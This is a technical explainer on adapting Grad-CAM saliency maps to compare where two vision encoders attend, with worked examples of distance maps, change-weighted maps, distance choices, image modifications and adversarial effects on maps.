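# Comparing where two vision encoders attend with gradient-based saliency maps

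## Grad-CAM for classifiers, and what encoders lack

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The encoder does not assign the image to a class. Other programs use the embedding to classify the image, search for similar ones or steer a robot. One encoder can serve many such programs, so developers often have several to choose from, and sometimes an owner suspects that a rival's encoder is a copy. In both situations, it is useful to know whether two encoders rely on the same regions of a given image.

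Researchers usually approach this with saliency maps, which are heatmaps over an image that score how much each region matters to a chosen output of a network. The best-known method comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. They designed it chiefly for classifiers, which output one score per class, and it needs some changes before it works on an encoder.

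Some comparisons of encoders use a different method to make each encoder's map. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (Sharma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares three encoders on first-person video frames of people handling objects. SigLIP was trained on images paired with text, DINOv2 on images alone, and the paper's own encoder, CAIP, mainly on video paired with hand movements. CAIP's maps centre on the hands and the object in them, SigLIP's scatter over the background, and DINOv2's divide the scene by appearance. But SigLIP's maps show the weights of its final pooling step, while CAIP's show the weights of a pooling step that also takes in a written instruction, after some contrast adjustment. DINOv2's show principal components, the directions in which its features vary most across the image. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge these differences, explaining that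 the three designs expose spatial information in different ways. Still, a reader cannot tell from the maps alone whether a difference between two of them comes from the encoders or from the calculations.

A Grad-CAM style map can be calculated the same way for every encoder in a comparison. In *StegGuard*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present a method for recognising stolen encoders. It hides a string of bits in an image and tries to read the string back from the suspect encoder's embedding. To explain why this works, they drew Grad-CAM style maps for an original encoder, copies of it and separately trained encoders, and argued that the copies respond to the same part of the image as the original.

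### Activation maps, gradients and label-free training

Many encoders are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, layer after layer. Each filter, or channel, produces a grid of values that records how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. This grid is called the channel's activation map, written A_k for channel k. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels with grids of only 7 by 7 cells, as Karjauv and Albayrak (2024) note in *LaFAM*. Global average pooling then replaces each grid with its mean, and the resulting 2,048 numbers can serve directly as the embedding, written f(x) for an image x. Averaging discards position, so a saliency map has to use the grids to recover where each pattern occurred.

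It does so with gradients. A gradient is a set of slopes. If raising one cell of an activation map by a tiny amount raises the network's output by half that amount, the gradient of the output at that cell is 0.5. One backward pass through a trained network gives all of these slopes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this as a large part of the appeal of gradient methods in their review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

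Classifiers learn from labelled images. The encoders in Ren and colleagues' experiments learned without labels, by three methods that have become standard reference points. One is SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It makes two altered versions of every image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, then trains the network to give the two versions similar outputs. For versions i and j of one image the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

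loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k≠i exp(s_ik / τ) ]

where s_ij is the cosine similarity of the two outputs, k runs over all the other versions in the batch, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when j lies much closer to i than anything else does. With the default batch of 4,096 images, each pair has 8,190 other versions to stand out from. A small extra network sits between the embedding and the loss during training, and the developers discard it afterwards.

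*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduces MoCo, which follows the same idea but keeps the outputs of earlier batches in a queue, so that the number of contrasting images no longer depends on the batch size. A second encoder produces the stored outputs. At each step, its parameters become a weighted average of their old values (99.9%) and those of the encoder in training (0.1%). *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces MAE, the masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing images instead of comparing them. It removes a random 75% of an image's patches, passes the rest through the encoder, and trains a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels. Only the encoder is kept after training. It is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and computes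 a vector for each.

Newer label-free methods include the DINO family, which trains a network to match a slowly changing average of itself across different crops of an image. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) describes this scheme in detail. A later DINO model, presented in *DINOv3* (2025), reached leading results on a range of tasks with one frozen encoder.

### Grad-CAM step by step

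A classifier's final layer computes one score per class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time.

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the activation maps A_k of the last convolutional layer and the score y of the class of interest, before the softmax.
2. Compute the gradient of y at every cell of every activation map, ∂y/∂A_k,ij, where i and j are the row and column of the cell.
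3. Average the gradients over each map to get one channel weight: alpha_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k,ij, where Z is the number of cells in the grid.
4. Multiply each activation map by its weight and add the results: Σ_k alpha_k A_k.
5. Set every negative cell of the sum to zero. This operation has the name ReLU.
6. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image by interpolation and display it as colours.

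After the averaging in step 3, each channel has a single weight for the whole image, so the gradients determine which channels count and the activation maps alone determine which regions the saliency map highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it combines the most abstract patterns with the remaining spatial detail. They applied the ReLU because they were interested in evidence for the class. When they used the maps to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

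Grad-CAM maps are coarse. VGG-16, one of the networks the researchers used, gives a 14 by 14 grid. ResNet-50 gives a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Thin bicycles were missing from some of the researchers' maps, and they suspected that low resolution was the cause. Two networks could rely on different details inside the same block and still produce the same map.

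Suppose a network has two channels, each a grid of four cells, and the score for "cat" is y = 2 × mean(A_1) − mean(A_2). Channel 1 might respond to whiskers and channel 2 to hooves. If the means are 1.5 and 1, the score is 2. Raising any one cell of A_1 by 1 raises its mean by 0.25 and the score by 0.5, so alpha_1 = 0.5. By the same reasoning, alpha_2 = −0.25.

| Cell | A_1 | A_2 | 0.5 × A_1 − 0.25 × A_2 | After ReLU |
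|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The map is hottest at the top left, weaker at the bottom right, and blank where the hooves are. Before the ReLU, the four cells add up to 2, which is the score. This holds for simple networks like this one, where a linear layer directly follows the pooling. In such networks, the channel weights equal the classifier's weights (here 2 and −1) divided by Z, so Grad-CAM matches an older method, class activation mapping, up to the constant factor 1/Z. In networks with more layers between the activation maps and the score, the weights are only a local approximation.

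The sign of the starting number also matters. The original Grad-CAM starts from the class score, but Ren and colleagues describe Grad-CAM for classifiers as starting from the cross-entropy, a loss that measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. Cross-entropy falls as the correct class's score rises, so its gradient with respect to that score is negative. If the scores of the other classes stay fixed in the example, both weights change sign, and the ReLU leaves only the top right cell, which is the evidence against "cat".

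### One network, many maps

Selvaraju and colleagues let Grad-CAM start from any differentiable output, not only a class score. A differentiable output is a number that changes smoothly with the activations, and the one chosen is the target of the map. They tried the log probability of a caption and the score of an answer to a question. For a photograph of a fire hydrant and a question about its colour, the map for the answer "red" covers the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covers the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. The network and image were the same each time, so a description of which regions a network relies on has to include the target.

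Maps from two classifiers for the same task are fairly easy to compare because the classifiers share their targets. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from a search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Its test accuracy was 82%, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They then retrained it on the same number of pictures, with more male nurses and female doctors. Accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set, and the maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. For one picture, both networks correctly answered "nurse", and only the maps showed a difference between them. The comparison makes sense because the score for "nurse" means the same thing in both networks. It also assumes that the maps reflect what the networks do, which needs separate tests.

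### Two meanings of "attention"

Much of this literature calls the bright part of a saliency map the network's attention. Ren and colleagues write of "the encoder's attention", and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks*, measure "visual attention accuracy" as the share of a map that falls on the object. The word is used loosely here, since two of the three original encoders in the StegGuard experiments were plain ResNets, which have no attention mechanism.

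A transformer computes attention weights during the forward pass, without any target or gradient. When it updates the vector for one patch, it mixes in the vectors of other patches, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mixture, which add up to 1. A patch can have a large weight and still have little influence on the output, because its influence also depends on the content of its vector. For example, Sharma and colleagues observed that the weights in SigLIP's pooling step often concentrate on a few patches of uninformative background.

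Attention weights also can't be used to compare a transformer with a network that has none. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) tests indirectly whether the regions that DINO's attention weights pick out are informative to other models. It crops a 48-by-48-pixel square, 2.1% of the image, and gives the crop to a ResNet-50 to classify.

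### No class score and nothing to compare with

An encoder outputs a vector rather than a class score, but a gradient map must start from a single number. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) explain that picking one component of the vector does not help, because the components of an embedding have no known meaning. They contrast this with a cancer model that has two outputs, the risk of death with treatment and the risk without it. A doctor knows what each output means, and so can ask for an explanation of either one or of the difference between them. Karjauv and Albayrak conclude that the usual class activation methods do not apply to encoders trained without labels.

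Comparing two encoders is even harder. If they were trained separately, there is no reason for component 17 of one embedding to correspond to component 17 of the other. The embeddings may not even have the same length. For example, a ResNet-50 normally outputs 2,048 numbers and a ResNet-18 outputs 512. The encoders therefore have no common output to compute both saliency maps for, as the two classifiers did with "nurse".

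A contrastive training loss such as SimCLR's is a single number, but it can't readily replace the class score at test time because it measures how an image relates to other images, and a single test image comes with no partner or contrasting set. Chen and colleagues therefore call it "almost impossible to compute gradients for a single image in testing." Mathematically, that is too strong, since one can differentiate any smooth function of one embedding, such as its length. But without other images for comparison, no such function is the obvious choice.

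If a saliency map is computed using other images, it depends on which images are used. *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2024) criticizes maps based on a contrastive loss because the loss depends heavily on the batch size and the type of image alteration. Two encoders' maps might then differ because of their batches. MAE's loss needs only one image, but it also needs a random mask and the decoder, which the developers discarded.

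Ren and colleagues avoid both difficulties by supplying the partner image themselves. They give the encoder a clean image and a copy that carries a hidden message, and use the distance between the two embeddings as the target.

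## Computing the map from a clean and a modified image

A saliency map with this target is called a distance map. Ren and colleagues give one paragraph on how they made their distance maps, and the procedure below fills in the details they leave out. It uses the squared Euclidean distance as the target.

1. Run the clean image x through the encoder and store its embedding f(x). From here on, treat f(x) as a constant.
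2. Run the modified image x' through the same encoder. Keep its embedding f(x') and the activation maps A_k(x') of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
3. Compute the target, D = ||f(x') − f(x)||². This means subtracting the embeddings component by component, squaring the differences and adding them up.
4. Continue as in ordinary Grad-CAM, with D in place of the class score: backpropagate to get the channel weights alpha_k, form the sum Σ_k alpha_k A_k(x'), apply the ReLU, and lay the enlarged result over x'.

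The encoder has to run in evaluation mode because, in training mode, some layers rescale each image using the others in the batch, so the clean image would influence the modified one. If both images go through as one batch, the map uses only the gradients for x'.

Ren and colleagues describe their method in one paragraph, and two readers could follow it faithfully but produce different maps. They do not specify which distance they used, which layer the activation maps came from, which sign the target had, or how many images they mapped. They also write that the gradient runs back to the input image, whereas Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer.

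There are other ways to get a target besides using a pair of images. Chen and colleagues use triplets of training images, and *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (2024) uses a stand-in vector for each class. The advantage of a pair is that it needs no labels or training set.

### What the channel weights measure

If the embedding is simply the pooled activations, its component f_k is the mean of A_k, and the weights have a short formula. Raising one cell of A_k(x') by a tiny amount raises f_k(x') by 1/Z of that amount, where Z is the number of cells. Raising f_k(x') in turn changes D at a rate of 2(f_k(x') − f_k(x)). Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient:

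∂D/∂A_k,ij(x') = (2/Z)(f_k(x') − f_k(x))

The cell's position does not appear on the right-hand side, so every cell of a channel has the same gradient, and averaging leaves it unchanged:

alpha_k = (2/Z)(f_k(x') − f_k(x))

The weight of a channel is therefore proportional to the change in its mean. The weight is positive if the modification raised the mean and negative if the modification lowered it. For such an encoder, the backward pass is unnecessary because two forward passes supply everything in the formula.

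The two-channel network from the earlier example becomes an encoder if we use its two means as the embedding. Suppose the activations in that example come from the modified image, and the clean image lacks the weaker patch of whiskers at the bottom right. The clean embedding is (1, 1) and the modified one is (1.5, 1), so D = 0.5² = 0.25. The weights are alpha_1 = (2/4) × 0.5 = 0.25 and alpha_2 = 0.

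| Cell | A_1, clean | A_1, modified | A_2, both images | Distance map | Change-weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The distance map has its highest values at the top left, where nothing changed. The modification added whiskers at the bottom right, which gave the whisker channel a positive weight. Grad-CAM then multiplied that weight by the channel's activations across the whole image, including those for the whiskers already there.

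Fainter modifications make this worse, and hidden messages are meant to be nearly invisible. If the new patch has strength 0.2 instead of 2, the weight falls to 0.025 and the map's values are 0.1 at the top left and 0.005 at the bottom right. The unchanged cell is now 20 times as hot as the changed one, up from twice as hot. Once software rescales the colours to the map's maximum, the changed cell is practically invisible.

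### Weighting by the change in activations

Splitting the modified activations into two parts shows where the unwanted heat comes from:

Σ_k alpha_k A_k(x') = Σ_k alpha_k A_k(x) + Σ_k alpha_k (A_k(x') − A_k(x))

The first term on the right places heat wherever the affected channels were already active in the clean image, while the second places it only where activations changed. Keeping only the second term gives the change-weighted map, shown in the last column of the table. This map is derived from the algebra above and is not an established method. Ren and colleagues do not describe it, and it still needs testing on real encoders.

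Before the ReLU, the cells of the change-weighted map add up to 2D, so halving each cell divides D exactly among the regions of the image. Summing A_k(x') − A_k(x) over the grid gives Z(f_k(x') − f_k(x)), and multiplying by alpha_k gives 2(f_k(x') − f_k(x))², which adds up to 2D over all channels. The factor of 2 arises because the slope of a squared distance grows linearly from zero as the embedding moves away, so the final slope is twice the average. The cells of the ordinary distance map don't generally add up to 2D. In the example, D is 0.25 and the only nonzero cell of the change-weighted map is 0.5, while the cells of the ordinary map add up to 1.5, most of which is unrelated to the modification.

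The sum is still 2D if a linear layer follows the pooling. If the encoder has nonlinear layers after the chosen activation maps, the gradient at x' is only a local slope, so the sum is only approximately 2D. The difference between the sum and 2D shows how good the approximation is, and checking it takes little compute.

Some cells can be negative. Suppose the modification also weakens the old whiskers at the top left from 4 to 3, while the new ones reach 3. The mean still rises from 1 to 1.5, and the change-weighted map is −0.25 at the top left and 0.75 at the bottom right. The negative cell marks a change that moved the embedding back towards its starting point. A ReLU would set that cell to zero and leave a total larger than 2D, so it is better to show this map with one colour for positive cells and another for negative ones.

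The subtraction also requires each cell to cover the same part of the scene in both images. Adding noise, blur or a hidden message preserves this alignment, but cropping, flipping or rotating the picture breaks it, so the subtraction might compare a cat's ear with the wall behind it.

If the whiskers only move from one corner to another, the mean does not change, so D is zero and both maps are blank. The blank maps are correct for the embedding, because pooling discards position, but they are not evidence that the activations stayed the same.

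The ordinary distance map shows where the channels that the modification strengthened are active in the modified image. This may be of interest when comparing encoders, since the maps for two encoders that detect the same change with whisker channels would both highlight whiskers. But the highlighted region is often not where the encoder detected the modification.

### Which distance, which sign, which image

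The unsquared distance, √D, gives the same map as the squared distance, D, after rescaling for display, because it only divides every weight by 2√D, which is constant across the image. The choice matters only if someone averages raw maps over many images, since squaring gives more influence to the images whose embeddings moved furthest.

Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, behaves differently because it depends only on the directions of the embeddings and ignores their lengths. Write u and u' for the clean and modified embeddings scaled to length 1, and c for their cosine similarity. For a pooled embedding the weights are

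alpha_k = (c u'_k − u_k) / (Z ||f(x')||)

In the example, c is about 0.981, and the weights are 0.015 for the whisker channel and −0.023 for the hoof channel. The hoof channel's weight is larger in magnitude even though the channel did not change, because strengthening it would turn the embedding back towards its original direction and so reduce the cosine distance. Before the ReLU, the map's values are 0.060 at the top left, −0.091 at the top right and 0.030 at the bottom right, which add up to zero apart from rounding. The sum is always zero for a pooled embedding, since multiplying all the activations by the same factor leaves the cosine unchanged. Every such map therefore has equal totals of positive and negative heat, and the ReLU removes the negative part.

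There are still reasons to use the cosine. SimCLR's training loss compares images by cosine similarity, although it does so on the output of a small extra network that developers discard after training. The cosine also stays the same when all activations grow by the same factor, as they might when contrast rises. A study should use the same distance for both encoders.

As with class scores and cross-entropy, swapping distance for similarity reverses the sign of every weight, and the ReLU then keeps the opposite regions. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign deliberately in one variant of Grad-CAM: negating the gradient of a class score highlights the regions that count against the class. With a pair of images, there is a second way to reverse the sign, which is to draw the map on the clean image instead of the modified one. Strengthening a channel in x' moves the embeddings further apart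 if the modification had already strengthened it, while strengthening the same channel in x brings them closer together. The whisker example gives these four maps:

| Target | Drawn on the clean image | Drawn on the modified image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, D | blank | 1 top left, 0.5 bottom right |
| Similarity, −D | 1 top left | blank |

The pattern reverses if the modification removes something. Suppose the clean image has both patches of whiskers and the modification covers the bottom-right one with a square. The distance map on x' is then blank, and the one on x highlights both corners. A real encoder has hundreds or thousands of channels, and some strengthen while others weaken, so its map is seldom entirely blank. The ReLU still hides every region where the weakened channels dominate. Two encoders may therefore appear to attend to different places when one mostly gained activation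 and the other mostly lost it.

The change-weighted map avoids this problem because it is the same whichever image you start from. Starting from x instead of x' reverses the signs of both the weights and the change in activations, and the two reversals cancel. The map therefore handles additions and removals alike.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022) study what makes an encoder treat two images as alike by taking the gradient of the cosine similarity with respect to each image. Their simplest Grad-CAM variant, which they use as a baseline, keeps only the positive gradients and multiplies them with the activations cell by cell, without averaging over the channel first. They criticise it for explaining each image separately when the score depends on both. The distance map has a similar weakness. As the split above shows, the clean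 image affects the channel weights, but the regions come from the modified image alone.

### Very small changes

Suppose the modification adds a small change d to the pixels, so that x' = x + d. The encoder's Jacobian, J, is the table of slopes of every embedding component with respect to every pixel. For a small enough d, the embedding moves by about Jd, and therefore

D ≈ ||Jd||² = dᵀJᵀJd

The gradient of D with respect to the pixels of x' is about 2JᵀJd. J converts the pixel change d into a shift in the embedding, and Jᵀ then maps that shift back to every pixel that could have contributed to it, including pixels that did not change.

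For example, an encoder might take a two-pixel image and output one number, 3 times the first pixel plus the second. Its Jacobian is (3, 1). If the modification adds 0.1 to the second pixel only, the embedding moves by 0.1, and the gradient of the squared distance D between the embeddings is (0.6, 0.2). The unchanged first pixel gets three times the gradient of the second because the encoder is three times as sensitive to it. Multiplying each gradient by the change in its pixel gives (0, 0.02). This map is nonzero only at the second pixel and adds up to 2D, as the change-weighted map does for activations.

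The input gradient therefore depends on both where the image changed and where the encoder is sensitive, so we can't tell from the gradient alone which of the two gave a region a large gradient.

The formula also shows that the gradient is zero when d is zero, as it is for an unmodified image. This is because a distance cannot be negative, so zero is its minimum. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), which presents a training method, meets the same problem when looking for the small change that most disturbs a network's output. The first derivative is zero at the starting point, so the method uses the second-order term to find the direction in which the network is most sensitive. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) reaches the same result for the cosine distance between speech embeddings.

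Both methods find the most sensitive direction by power iteration, which starts from a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix of second derivatives. For the squared distance between embeddings, that matrix is 2JᵀJ at the clean image. Taking the input gradient for a small random change is therefore one step of power iteration, which turns the random direction towards the one the encoder is most sensitive to. *Virtual Adversarial Training* reports that a single step was enough for high performance on several benchmarks. That result is for training and uses a different measure of distance, but it suggests that a map made from faint noise may depend much more on the encoder than on the noise.

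Software usually stretches a map's colours to its own maximum, so an embedding that barely moved can produce as vivid a map as one that moved a long way. It helps to report D with each map, divided by that encoder's typical squared distance between unrelated images, because raw distances are not comparable across encoders. It is also useful to halve d and redraw the map. If the rescaled map keeps its shape, the small-change formula is probably a fair guide.

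The matrix JᵀJ can be used on its own to compare networks. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) uses this kind of matrix to predict which distortions of a photograph people will notice most and least. Two models can give quite different predictions for the same photograph, and experiments with human observers can show which is closer to human vision. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) develops a method for comparing the local sensitivities of several models around one image, even when their outputs have different lengths. The choice of modification can therefore bias a comparison of saliency maps. If a distortion barely changes one encoder's output but strongly changes the other's, that difference is little evidence of how the two would respond to anything else.

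### Choosing the modification

The target depends on both images, so each distance map is specific to one modification. Six kinds of modification are in common use or easy to produce.

| Modification | Which pixels change | What a hot region can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One known block | A response to the lost content, or to the covering patch |
| Blur | Edges and texture | Reliance on fine detail |
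| Random noise | All, about equally | Sensitivity to noise |
| Training-style augmentation | Usually all | Features that training has not made stable |
| Adversarial change | Those that most affect one chosen network | A weak point of that network |
| Hidden message | Those that a trained network selects | A response to that network's pattern |

Because the location of an occlusion is known, an experimenter can cover one block, draw the map, and check whether it highlights that block. The ordinary distance map may fail this test even when the gradients are correct, for the reasons given above. Occlusion also works without gradients. Sammani and colleagues slide a 64-by-64-pixel square across one image of a pair in 8-pixel steps and record how far the similarity falls at each position.

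They found that covering a square of the image often made the background look important. When the square covers part of an object, the visible remainder can keep the similarity high, so the covered part seems not to matter. They also tried covering random areas of both images at once, using 100 combinations of masks, each hiding 10% to 30% of the image. This improved some of their example maps but did worse than the simple version on nearly all of their numerical tests. They attribute the worse results to the method's blocky maps, in which many pixels share the same value and the tests cannot rank them. A small embedding distance D after occlusion therefore does not show that the encoder ignores the covered region.

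Blurring one region of an image tests whether fine detail there matters, and it avoids the hard edges of a black square. Random noise is more useful for comparing the sensitivity of two encoders, because it treats all parts of the image alike. Noise is as often negative as positive, so when it is small, the input gradients from many draws largely cancel in the average. Multiplying each gradient by its own noise before averaging prevents this cancellation. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel with variance σ², the average for each pixel approaches 2σ² times the sum of the squared slopes of all embedding components with respect to that pixel. In the two-pixel example, that is 18σ² for the first pixel and 2σ² for the second. The resulting map depends on the image, the encoder and the decision to use noise, but not on any particular modification.

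Augmentations such as colour distortion are a natural choice for encoders trained without labels, but they affect some encoders more than others. SimCLR's training discourages any response to colour changes, while MAE's does not. A colour change would therefore probably move MAE's embedding further in relative terms, and a difference between the maps might reflect only the difference in training methods.

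The strength of the augmentation matters too. Sammani and colleagues show examples in which maps from a single strength highlight regions that do not correspond between the two images. They address this by averaging the gradients over a range of strengths, in practice by blending one image into the other in steps of a tenth. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, versions of this method scored best on five of seven measures for a SimCLRv2 encoder and on six of seven for a wider one, though the gains were often small. On one measure, which adds the most important pixels first and tracks how fast the similarity recovers, the best averaged version scored 0.901, against 0.899 for a version without averaging. Averaging is a simple way to reduce the risk of choosing a bad strength, and it doesn't require a new kind of map.

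An adversarial change is a barely visible alteration that an attacker computes from a network's gradients to have a large effect. For an encoder, the attacker can try to make D as large as possible. The search has to start from a small random change because the gradient at the clean image is zero. The result shows what the encoder is most vulnerable to, which may have little to do with what it normally uses. It is also specific to the encoder the attacker had access to. If a change designed for encoder A barely affects encoder B's output, then B's map shows its response to a faint pattern that has no particular significance for B. A fair comparison would make one adversarial image for each encoder and run both encoders on both images.

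The hidden messages in StegGuard have a similar bias. Ren and colleagues train the network that hides the message together with the one that reads it, with the original encoder fixed between them. The training loss penalises wrongly read bits and visible differences from the clean image. The hiding network therefore learns patterns that can still be read after the image passes through this particular encoder. Copied and independent encoders both receive images tuned to the original. This helps to catch copies, but it makes the maps a poor guide to how an independent encoder handles images in general.

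The messages are also not extremely faint. Ren and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image fidelity, of 29.8, 34.9 and 32.1 decibels for their three original encoders. This means a typical change of about 8, 5 and 6 levels per pixel on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The small-change formula may not be accurate for changes of that size, and halving the change would be a sensible check. Each image also gets a new message of 64 random bits, and the same photograph with a different message could give a different map. Averaging over several messages would show how much of the map depends on the photograph and the encoder.

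### Grad-CAM maps under adversarial change

Most studies of how adversarial changes affect Grad-CAM have used classifiers, but they still show how far a map can move when the image looks the same to a person.

In an early test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave the class "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat, and the researchers concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. But they kept the two original classes as targets and did not show a map for "airliner", the network's new top prediction. The tiny probability for "boxer" also doesn't mean that the evidence for the dog had gone. Grad-CAM starts from the score before the softmax, and a very high "airliner" score is enough to push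 the other probabilities towards zero.

Maps can look much less stable when the target changes along with the prediction. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) altered images by shifting pixels slightly instead of changing their values. People who saw an altered image beside its original picked the altered one as more realistic 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers made three altered versions of a bicycle photograph, and an Inception-v3 classifier labelled them as a goldfish, a dog and a cat. Class activation maps, a predecessor of Grad-CAM, highlighted completely different regions in the three versions.

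When the classifier correctly labelled a second photograph "cinema", the map covered a tower and a building. After each of three attacks changed the label to "missile", the map covered only the tower. Xiao and colleagues then gave the same altered images to a version of the classifier trained to resist attacks. Two of the attacks failed, and the maps for those images covered the building again. The third still succeeded, and its map stayed on the tower. In these examples the map changed with the label, so much of the movement may reflect the switch from one class to another rather than a change in how the network processes the picture.

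Two later studies measured the movement over whole datasets. In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) trained five networks to recognise 50 people. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed step ε in whichever direction increases the loss. They computed the attack on ResNet-50 and gave the modified images to all five networks. They compared the maps from before and after the attack using a dissimilarity score based on local image structure, which is 0 for identical maps and at most 1.

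| Network | Map dissimilarity, ε = 0.01 | Map dissimilarity, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.099 | 0.127 | 91.9% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.128 | 0.292 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 70.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.085 | 0.262 | 90.9% | 92.2% | 61.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.161 | 0.296 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 25.3% |
| Xception | 0.162 | 0.280 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 56.4% |

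Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that networks fail under attack because the regions they rely on shift. VGG-16 fits this account, since its maps moved least at the larger step and it made few additional mistakes. The other results fit less well. At the smaller step, the average dissimilarity had already reached half its value at the larger step, but accuracy had hardly changed or had even risen slightly, so a map can evidently move a good deal without changing the network's answer. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 had almost the same dissimilarity at the end, but one still recognised 71% of the faces and the other only 25%.

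An attack can also change the prediction while leaving the map largely the same. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, compared Grad-CAM maps of clean and attacked images for four attacks, using two ResNets and a transformer. One of the attacks, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. It succeeded on 100% of the images for every network and dataset but left the maps very similar overall, although many individual images were exceptions. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that attacks tend to shift the highlighted region only slightly, to a nearby place, with wide variation between images.

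These results do not apply directly to distance maps. Each of the studies could compare a clean image's map with an attacked image's map, but a distance map has no clean version because D is zero and the map is blank when the image is unmodified. The equivalent test would compare maps for several modifications of the same image. If changing the hidden message alters one encoder's map as much as switching encoders does, the difference between the two encoders' maps is little evidence that they attend to different places.

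An attacker can also manipulate the map itself. *SentiNet* (2018), a defence that uses Grad-CAM to locate adversarial patches, reports an experiment in which optimising the image precisely controlled the Grad-CAM output. In a dispute over a copied encoder, whoever chooses the modified images could influence the maps in the same way, so both sides would need to agree on the images, or on a method for generating them, before computing any maps.

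## Other starting points for the gradient

A distance map needs a modified copy of the image, and the choice of modification affects the result. Researchers have proposed many other targets for networks that output embeddings, mostly to explain a single encoder. Nearly all multiply the embedding by a fixed vector and differ mainly in where that vector comes from.

### A proxy vector in place of a class

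*Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* presents EmbeddingCAM, which uses a proxy, a vector p that stands in for a class. The target is the dot product of the embedding and the proxy:

target = f(x) · p = Σ_k f_k(x) p_k

The proxy stays constant during the backward pass, and the remaining steps are the same as in ordinary Grad-CAM. If the embedding is the pooled activations, the channel weights are alpha_k = p_k / Z, where Z is the number of cells. Grad-CAM for classifiers is a special case in which the output vector has one score per class. A proxy with a 1 for "cat" and zeros elsewhere selects the "cat" score.

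EmbeddingCAM uses one of two proxies: the average embedding of a class's images, which requires labels, or the image's own embedding, which requires no other data. In the two-channel example, the modified image has the embedding (1.5, 1). Using this as the proxy gives weights of 0.375 and 0.25, and the map is 1.5 at the top left, 1 at the top right, 0 at the bottom left and 0.75 at the bottom right. EmbeddingCAM also scales the proxy to length 1, which would divide every value in the map by the same constant. The top-right cell, which contains the hooves, now has the second-highest value because the hooves contribute to the embedding whether or not they changed.

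Crabbé and van der Schaar derive the same target differently. They imagine computing a separate map for each component of the embedding and summing the maps, each weighted by its component's value, so that inactive components contribute nothing. Computing hundreds of maps would be slow, but if the mapping method is linear in its target, as Grad-CAM is before the ReLU, a single map for the dot product f(x) · f(x̃) gives the same sum. Here f(x) is held constant and only the input x̃ varies.

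This target has two useful properties. If the underlying method divides its target completely among the regions, the map adds up to the squared length of the embedding, apart from a constant baseline. The example map adds up to 3.25, which is 1.5² + 1². The map also stays the same if every embedding rotates in the same way, because rotation preserves dot products. Two encoders whose embeddings differ only by a rotation therefore get the same map, as they should, since they agree on every distance and angle between images.

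Maps for single components lack this property and are hard to interpret, even when training encourages each component to have its own meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 autoencoders this way on each of two image datasets. Encouraging separate meanings more strongly made the maps of different components slightly less alike for handwritten digits but more alike for simple shapes. They also used the dot-product target to compare encoders trained on digits for different tasks. The average correlation between two encoders' maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44.

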